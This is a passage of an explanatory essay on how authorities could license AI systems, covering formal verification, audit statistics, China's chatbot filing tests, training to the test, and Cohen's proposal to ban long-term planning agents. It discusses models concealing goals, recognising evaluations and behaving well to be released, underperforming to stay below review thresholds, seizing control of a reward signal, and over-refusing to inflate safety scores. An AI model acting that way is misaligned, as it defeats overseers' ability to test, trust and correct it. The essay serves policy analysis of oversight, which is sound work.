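More than a decade ago, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that developers build systems that provably keep human-friendly values even as they improve themselves. An AI designed from scratch could show its source code to reviewers, which a human cannot do. But they warned that if an AI's ability to deceive grew faster than its ability to give people signals they could check, an appearance of benevolence would do more harm than good.

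*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, sets out a fuller scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be only a limit on the probability of harm.

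Suppose the delivery firm wants to prove that a self-driving van will not hit a child outside the school. In the world model, the van travels at 9 metres a second, reacts in a tenth of a second, and slows by 7 metres a second each second when it brakes. It covers 0.9 metres before it brakes and 9² / (2 × 7) = 5.8 metres while braking, or 6.7 metres in total. If the van always sees a child at least 7 metres ahead, the firm can prove that it will stop in time.

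On an icy morning, the van might slow by only 1 metre per second each second and need about 41 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but its world model would no longer match the road. The firm could add ice to the model, but would then have to consider wet leaves, worn brakes, a dirty camera, and a child who runs out from behind a parked car 3 metres away.

This is the main objection to proofs about the physical world, and it applies much more strongly to a powerful AI system. A van affects one stretch of road, whereas a chatbot affects millions of people whose reactions no equation describes. Nobody has a mathematical definition of manipulation that a verifier could apply to its answers, either. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that anyone can obtain strong guarantees about such effects in the near term.

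Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 scheme, would instead apply proofs to safeguards around the AI model. *Regulating AGI* proposes software "harnesses" that check whether each action a model suggests obeys the safety rules before allowing it. He would extend this to "provable contracts", agreements that technology enforces automatically and that come with mathematical proofs. People would write the rules in advance rather than try to supervise every action, because humans think too slowly and a clever AI could bribe or blackmail them.

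This already works for a simple rule. The letting company's rent collector could send every withdrawal through a short program that blocks any amount over £500. An inspector could prove that no request gets a larger sum through that program. It would be harder to prove that the rent collector has no other way to move money, or that it won't make two withdrawals of £400. Both are problems of ordinary computer security, which often fails.

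Most safety rules are longer. Omohundro admits that expressing fields such as physics, engineering and economics precisely enough will take "enormous effort". A formal version of a text is typically 4 to 10 times as long as the original, and somebody must check that it means the same thing. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, spent around 20 person-years on the proof.

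Omohundro expects AI systems to write the proofs, which would reduce the effort required. The inspector would not have to trust those systems, because a small, simple program can check every step of a proof. She would still have to trust the computer that runs the checker, and she would have to read the rules herself, since a valid proof of the wrong rule is useless. If an AI translated the rules from English, it could introduce a mistake that no proof checker would detect.

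This kind of proof does not show what the system pursues. The program that limits withdrawals is just as secure whether the rent collector's goal is to help tenants or to ruin them. This helps an authority that cannot read a model's goal, because it can license the system anyway. But the proof replaces the third premise of Hibbard's case instead of supporting it, and the licence would then depend on limits to what the system can do. Nobody has yet written sufficient limits for systems that affect the world mainly through what they say to people.

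### How strong the evidence has to be

Courts use different standards of proof for different purposes, and a licensing authority could do the same. Suspicion justifies a closer look. A balance of evidence means a claim is more likely true than false. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its stated assumptions.

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden dangerous goal, and that an audit detects such a goal 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench does. Suppose also that the audit wrongly flags 20 per cent of the models without one. This second figure is a guess, because nobody has measured it for these tools. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 58 of the 100 that have such a goal and wrongly flag 180 of the 900 that don't. A flagged model would therefore have only a 24 per cent chance of having a hidden dangerous goal.

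If a second, independent audit of the same quality also flagged the model, the chance would rise to 48 per cent. A third such result would raise it to 73 per cent, enough to meet a balance-of-evidence standard. An authority would need to combine methods, some of which can provide stronger evidence than others.

| Method | What it could establish at present | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about its goals | Suspicion | Models can conceal goals, and can invent goals they do not have |
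| Automated audits | Suspicion | They miss many hidden behaviours, and few studies measure false alarms |
| Written reasoning | Balance of evidence, if it states a plan that the model then carries out | Harmless reasoning proves little, because the model can leave things out |
| Features, probes and the lens | Suspicion, or balance of evidence if removing a representation also changes the conduct | The inspector must know what to look for and have an innocent model for comparison |
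| Formal verification | Proof that a small program obeys a stated rule | It depends on the world model and leaves the AI model's goal unknown |

The table covers evidence that a model has a bad goal, but a licence requires the developer to show that it has none, which is harder. In the example, a model that passes one audit still has a 5.5 per cent chance of having a bad goal, down from 10. A balance of evidence would be far too weak a standard here, because every model starts with a 90 per cent chance of having no bad goal and would meet the standard before anyone had examined it. If the authority demanded mathematical proof, it could not license any large language model.

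The authority could instead set a numerical limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden goal. Four clean audits would meet it if the audits were independent. They might not be, because a model that recognised one audit and behaved well would probably recognise the others. Automated audits are often easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports an average realism score against real use of 4.6 per cent for its automated audits, and 32.8 per cent when the auditor had real tools and code. If all four audits shared that weakness, the fourth clean result would add little to the first.

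## Standard tests as a condition of approval

An authority that cannot read a model's goal could instead test the model and license it if it passes. Such a compliance test has four parts: a population of cases, a procedure, a pass mark and a consequence. For the letting company's rent collector, the population could be all the messages that tenants send to a landlord. Inspectors would draw 1,000 of these at random, give each to the model in a simulated office, and check every withdrawal it tried to make. The pass mark could be zero unauthorised withdrawals. If the model failed, the company would not be allowed to connect it to tenants' bank accounts.

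A research evaluation needs only the cases and the procedure. Researchers may change the procedure halfway through if it turns out to measure the wrong thing. A developer whose licence depended on the result could fairly object to such a change. The testing programme in S. 2938 is closer to research in that it has no pass mark.

In red-teaming, skilled people try to make a system fail by any means they can think of. Their successes prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. An authority could turn red-teaming into a compliance test by fixing the effort in advance. For example, it might approve a model only if five experts, working 40 hours each, all failed to get instructions for a bomb from it.

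### China's filing tests

China already uses compliance tests for chatbots. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if their public AI services could shape opinion or mobilise people. Companies generally wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence for deployment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a technical document published in early 2024 gave the assessment a clear standard.

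In 2024, TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document requires each company to build three question banks and test its own service on random samples from them.

| Test | Size of the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
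| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The 31 risks include inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, age discrimination, leaking trade secrets and invading privacy. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups. Because of this bank, a company can't pass by training its model to refuse every sensitive question, which would otherwise be the easiest way to get a high safety score.

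The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. If it does its own, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and the legal part of the assessment must sign the report, which the company submits to the regulator with its filing. The company must also check a random sample of 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable.

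The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps every number in the table but gives less weight to the two refusal rates, which appear only in an appendix "for reference". The 90 per cent pass mark is in the main text. Under the main text, companies must still refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Companies must also reassess a service after important updates.

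CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, written in December 2025 at a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies are rushing to develop new models and may not heed the standard. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so some companies helped write the standard they are tested against.

An average score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose a company builds a bank of 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 each on terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred. A model that gave a harmful answer to all 150 and a good answer to everything else would score about 92.5 per cent and pass. The refusal test is stricter. If its bank of 500 questions had 20 on each of those risks, the same model would refuse only about 88 per cent and fail. But a model that failed only on terrorism would refuse about 96 per cent and usually pass both tests.

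### Testing answers and testing aims

The Chinese tests measure what a model writes, which is the right thing to measure for many harms. A false accusation damages someone's reputation whatever objective the model was pursuing, and an official can recognise the accusation without understanding the model's parameters.

The tests do not measure objectives. The chatbot that earned a reward for long conversations could pass all three, because each of its answers might be harmless while the damage built up over months. TC260 tells developers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but its document contains no test for these abilities.

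An examiner can get evidence about a model's aim by choosing test cases where two possible aims would lead to different conduct, as researchers did when they moved the coin. For the chatbot, the cases could be 1,000 conversations in which the user mentions being tired and says goodnight. A model whose aim is to help should say goodnight too, while one whose aim is to prolong the conversation might ask another question. The pass mark could limit how often a model asks one. Such a test works only for aims the examiner has thought of, and a model trained to say goodnight could pass it and still keep people talking at other times.

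### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^1000

If a model's failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of a clean result in 1,000 trials is about 1 in 23,000. The chance is 37 per cent if the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and 5 per cent if it is about 0.3 per cent. After a clean result, statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, since a model with a higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

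If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent means 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To bring that upper limit down to ten a day, the authority would need about 3 million trials without a failure. That is feasible when a program can mark the results, as it can for withdrawals above £500, but not when people have to read every answer.

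By the same arithmetic, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on a model that fails 0.3 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the failure is something like giving away a recipe for a dangerous virus, one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If an examiner writes 20 versions of each of 50 questions, the model will probably answer all 20 versions of a question the same way. In the worst case, 1,000 clean answers count as only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

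The bound on the failure rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations run to more than 200 messages, and the model goes wrong in half of them. Its overall failure rate in use is then at least 0.5 per cent, or 50,000 failures a day if it handles 10 million conversations a day. A test that included no conversations of that length would miss all of these failures. The bound also stops applying when the developer retrains the model, a customer gives it new tools, or people find a new use for it.

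### Training to the test

Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in general, just as students who have seen the exam paper can get high marks without learning the subject. The Chinese standard suggests, as a safety measure, that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the standard's guidance on question banks does not tell companies to keep the questions for the final assessment separate from those used in training. A company that used the same questions for both would learn little from the final score.

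Questions can also leak by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet and people post test questions there. Testers can detect this by writing new questions of equal difficulty and comparing the scores. Researchers at Scale AI did so in 2024 with more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on them than on the published set, though the leading models did about as well on both. A licensing authority could run the same comparison routinely and reject a model's original score if the model does much worse on the new questions.

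In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions in a widely used test of general knowledge contained errors. If a compliance test had that many wrong answers in its key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 per cent and fail a pass mark of 95. A model that passed might have learned the mistakes from a leaked key. Developers would need a right to challenge questions, and the authority would have to publish or replace the disputed ones.

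Repeated attempts make it easier for a model that should fail to pass by luck. Suppose a model fails on 11 per cent of a very large pool of questions, and the law allows 10 per cent. With a random sample of 1,000 questions, it has about a one in six chance of passing. If the developer can take five separate samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. An authority should therefore record every attempt and require a real change to the model between them, which is hard to do when companies test themselves.

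### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product behaving differently when tested. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

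Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by testing on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. They only had to measure the car in conditions like ordinary use, and did not need to find the software or know why anyone had written it.

The Volkswagen case also supports inspection. US law already required manufacturers to disclose any device that reduced the effect of the pollution controls, and Volkswagen concealed the one it used. An engineer with the source code and enough time could have found the instructions. A language model, however, has no such line of code. It may learn to tell tests from real work just by training on large amounts of text and many graded tasks, even if no one at the company wants it to.

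Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one test transcript and one real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Both people and models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chat.

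Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones, which reason more often about how someone will grade them, are probably better at detecting tests. A test can still be valid if the model detects it and behaves as usual. But if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score describes only its conduct in tests. The authority could present the same cases in more and less realistic forms, and treat a large difference between the results as a reason not to rely on the score.

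### Agents that cannot be tested safely

For some systems, better tests might not help. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell and Hadfield, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" at all. Such an agent chooses between plans by how much it expects each to advance a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible.

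They argue that if people can withhold the reward an agent wants to maximise, the agent has a strong reason to remove their control when it gets the opportunity. An inspector who tests for this by giving the agent a real opportunity risks letting it succeed, but if the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well in order to be released. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, presents this dilemma as the central difficulty. Since no test is both safe and informative, the authority has no basis for granting a licence and should refuse it.

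In *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2024, Kraus asked whether a well-disguised test could get round the problem. Cohen replied that it would work for a while, until an agent could recognise it. Hundreds of papers might report success with weaker agents in the meantime, but their results would not show how an agent that recognised the test would behave.

The incentive depends on several assumptions, which Cohen set out in earlier work with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by seizing control of the reward signal, and it must be able to experiment with that signal without giving up much. A sufficiently advanced agent that met these conditions and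 could take control from people would probably do so to protect its reward.

Turner argues that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal, which is an objection to applying this to trained models. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". He claims only that nobody knows how to build one reliably. That may be enough to refuse a licence, since the burden of proof is on the developer.

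The break-in at Hugging Face supports the claim that informative tests can be dangerous, since OpenAI learned a good deal about its agents from an incident that harmed another company. But the claim that inspectors learn nothing from safe tests is too strong. An inspector could give an agent a real but small opportunity, such as access to an account holding £50. An impatient agent would take the money and fail, but a patient one would wait for something better, so a pass would rule out only some dangerous agents. Fake opportunities can also deter an agent that can't tell them from real ones. If 99 of every 100 apparent chances to escape are fakes, taking one is usually a mistake. However, deterring the agent doesn't show what it would do if it were sure an opportunity was real. Deterrence also fails against an agent that can recognise the fakes, which is the kind Cohen and colleagues are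 worried about.

Besides using tests, inspectors can examine a model's insides, with the limitations already described, or rely on its design as evidence. Cohen has proposed a design in which an agent works in a sealed room with one person and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door unlocks. Nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward, so it has no incentive to cause anything there.

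An inspector could read that reward rule and check the door. She would still need evidence that the trained agent cared only about the current episode, since the coin game shows that a correct reward does not guarantee this. The room would also make the agent inconvenient for many businesses, as Cohen admits.

To identify the systems a ban would cover, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power and training needed to produce them. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects even a very good imitation of a person to do only what people do. In 2024 he described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mostly from imitation. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, so fewer current models could qualify for the exemption. *Position* (2025) instead proposes identifying systems by the sequences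 of actions they carry out autonomously.

Cohen told Kraus that any workable rule would also stop some harmless systems, and that governments cannot wait until they can draw the line precisely. The more useful agents become, the more is lost by stopping harmless ones. But the argument requires banning only agents that can both escape control and recognise a test. Nobody knows exactly how capable an agent must be to do both, so an authority that accepts the argument would have to draw the line well below that level.

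This proposal resembles Hibbard's in that the ban depends on a system's objective, namely getting the best long-term result for some goal, as well as on its power. Hibbard wanted officials to read an objective and approve it. Cohen and colleagues would have them treat a whole class of objectives as grounds for refusal, which is easier because nobody has to write a safe objective. Officials could apply the rule directly to a planner whose code specifies how far ahead it plans. For a language model, they would again have to work out whether its learned goal extended further into the future than its training tasks.

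### Secret questions and gradual release

For systems that an authority can test, the simplest improvement is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. This makes it harder to train to the test and limits the damage from a leak. Replacing questions is expensive because each one stops being secret once a developer's computers have received it. An authority with 10,000 questions that used 1,000 new ones for each application would run out after ten applications. It could make them last longer by running the tests on a sealed machine that the developer cannot read. Secrecy does not stop a model from recognizing that a question looks like a test, even if it has never seen the question before.

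Staged approval better accounts for the difference between tests and use. The authority first lets the developer release the model to a small group of people with limited permissions, then widens the release if little goes wrong. Suppose the first stage allows 10,000 uses a day for 30 days. If none of the 300,000 uses leads to a serious failure, and the uses are independent, the failure rate is below about 0.001 per cent. At 10 million uses a day, the upper limit is then about 100 failures a day, compared with 30,000 after the laboratory test.

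The main advantage of this method is that the trials are real uses, but the first users may not resemble later ones. Volunteers, for example, are likely to be more careful than criminals. The figures also assume that monitors notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 200 a day. Damage that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, might not appear within 30 days. Gradual release is also a poor way to learn about a failure so serious that it must never happen, and a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withhold later stages of release.

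*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) gives staged approval a legal form. The scheme, which nobody has tried, would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The approval formula treats a higher score as better on all five, including risk. An authority could approve a system, refuse it, or approve it on conditions such as more detailed logs or a human veto. Certificates would expire, and the authority could revoke them after a serious incident.

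In high-risk uses, a system would have to reach the threshold on every dimension. If the threshold were 70, a system that scored 95 on four dimensions and 60 on human control would fail, despite its average of 88. This avoids the fault in China's averaged score, which lets high scores offset a low one. But the previous section's methods of finding a model's goal would not provide enough evidence to score alignment from 0 to 100.

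Monitoring after release is useful with any of these designs. Companies can log unusual withdrawals, collect complaints and search for patterns that no examiner anticipated. The Chinese standard requires companies to monitor what users type continuously and to act promptly on safety problems. Monitoring detects failures after they have happened, so it protects people best from small harms that recur.

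### Hassabis's standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, combines several of these ideas. It proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

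At first, developers of the most capable models would voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and test agents for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release.

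PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* suggests that a common testing process could avoid a separate licensing regime for every model. In the compulsory phase, however, a developer would need to pass the tests before selling a model, which amounts to a deployment licence. This requirement would also conflict with President Trump's executive order against mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the start, while Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA.

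The voluntary phase makes sense because an untried compulsory test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. But Hassabis does not define "effective and robust", and companies that dislike the tests would have a reason to keep disputing whether the tests meet that standard. A law could make the tests compulsory on a set date, or once they meet a measurable condition, such as catching most of a set of deliberately flawed models without failing too many sound ones.

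His plan addresses the risk that developers will train to the test. The body would update its evaluations regularly, perhaps every quarter, and replace those that had become too easy. It would first write them with developers' help and later write its own, which developers would not see. The resulting scores should be more trustworthy than those from companies' own tests. The funding is a weakness because the body would depend on the companies it examined, but a compulsory levy that no company could reduce would help.

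Capability tests would also determine which models the body examined. A model would count as frontier-class if it passed thresholds on a changing set of benchmarks, and all other models would be exempt. This tracks capability more directly than a compute threshold does, so it would catch a small model that had become as capable as a large one. But a developer that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to keep its model's score just below the threshold, and a model that can underperform on purpose could help it do so. Hassabis expects companies to seek the label for its prestige, which may be true of companies looking for customers but not of a company working in secret.

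Like any check at release, the review would miss models that do harm during development or that a company uses only internally. Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, so he does not think checks at release will always be sufficient. But the body would need to know what companies were training to judge when to ask for a slowdown.
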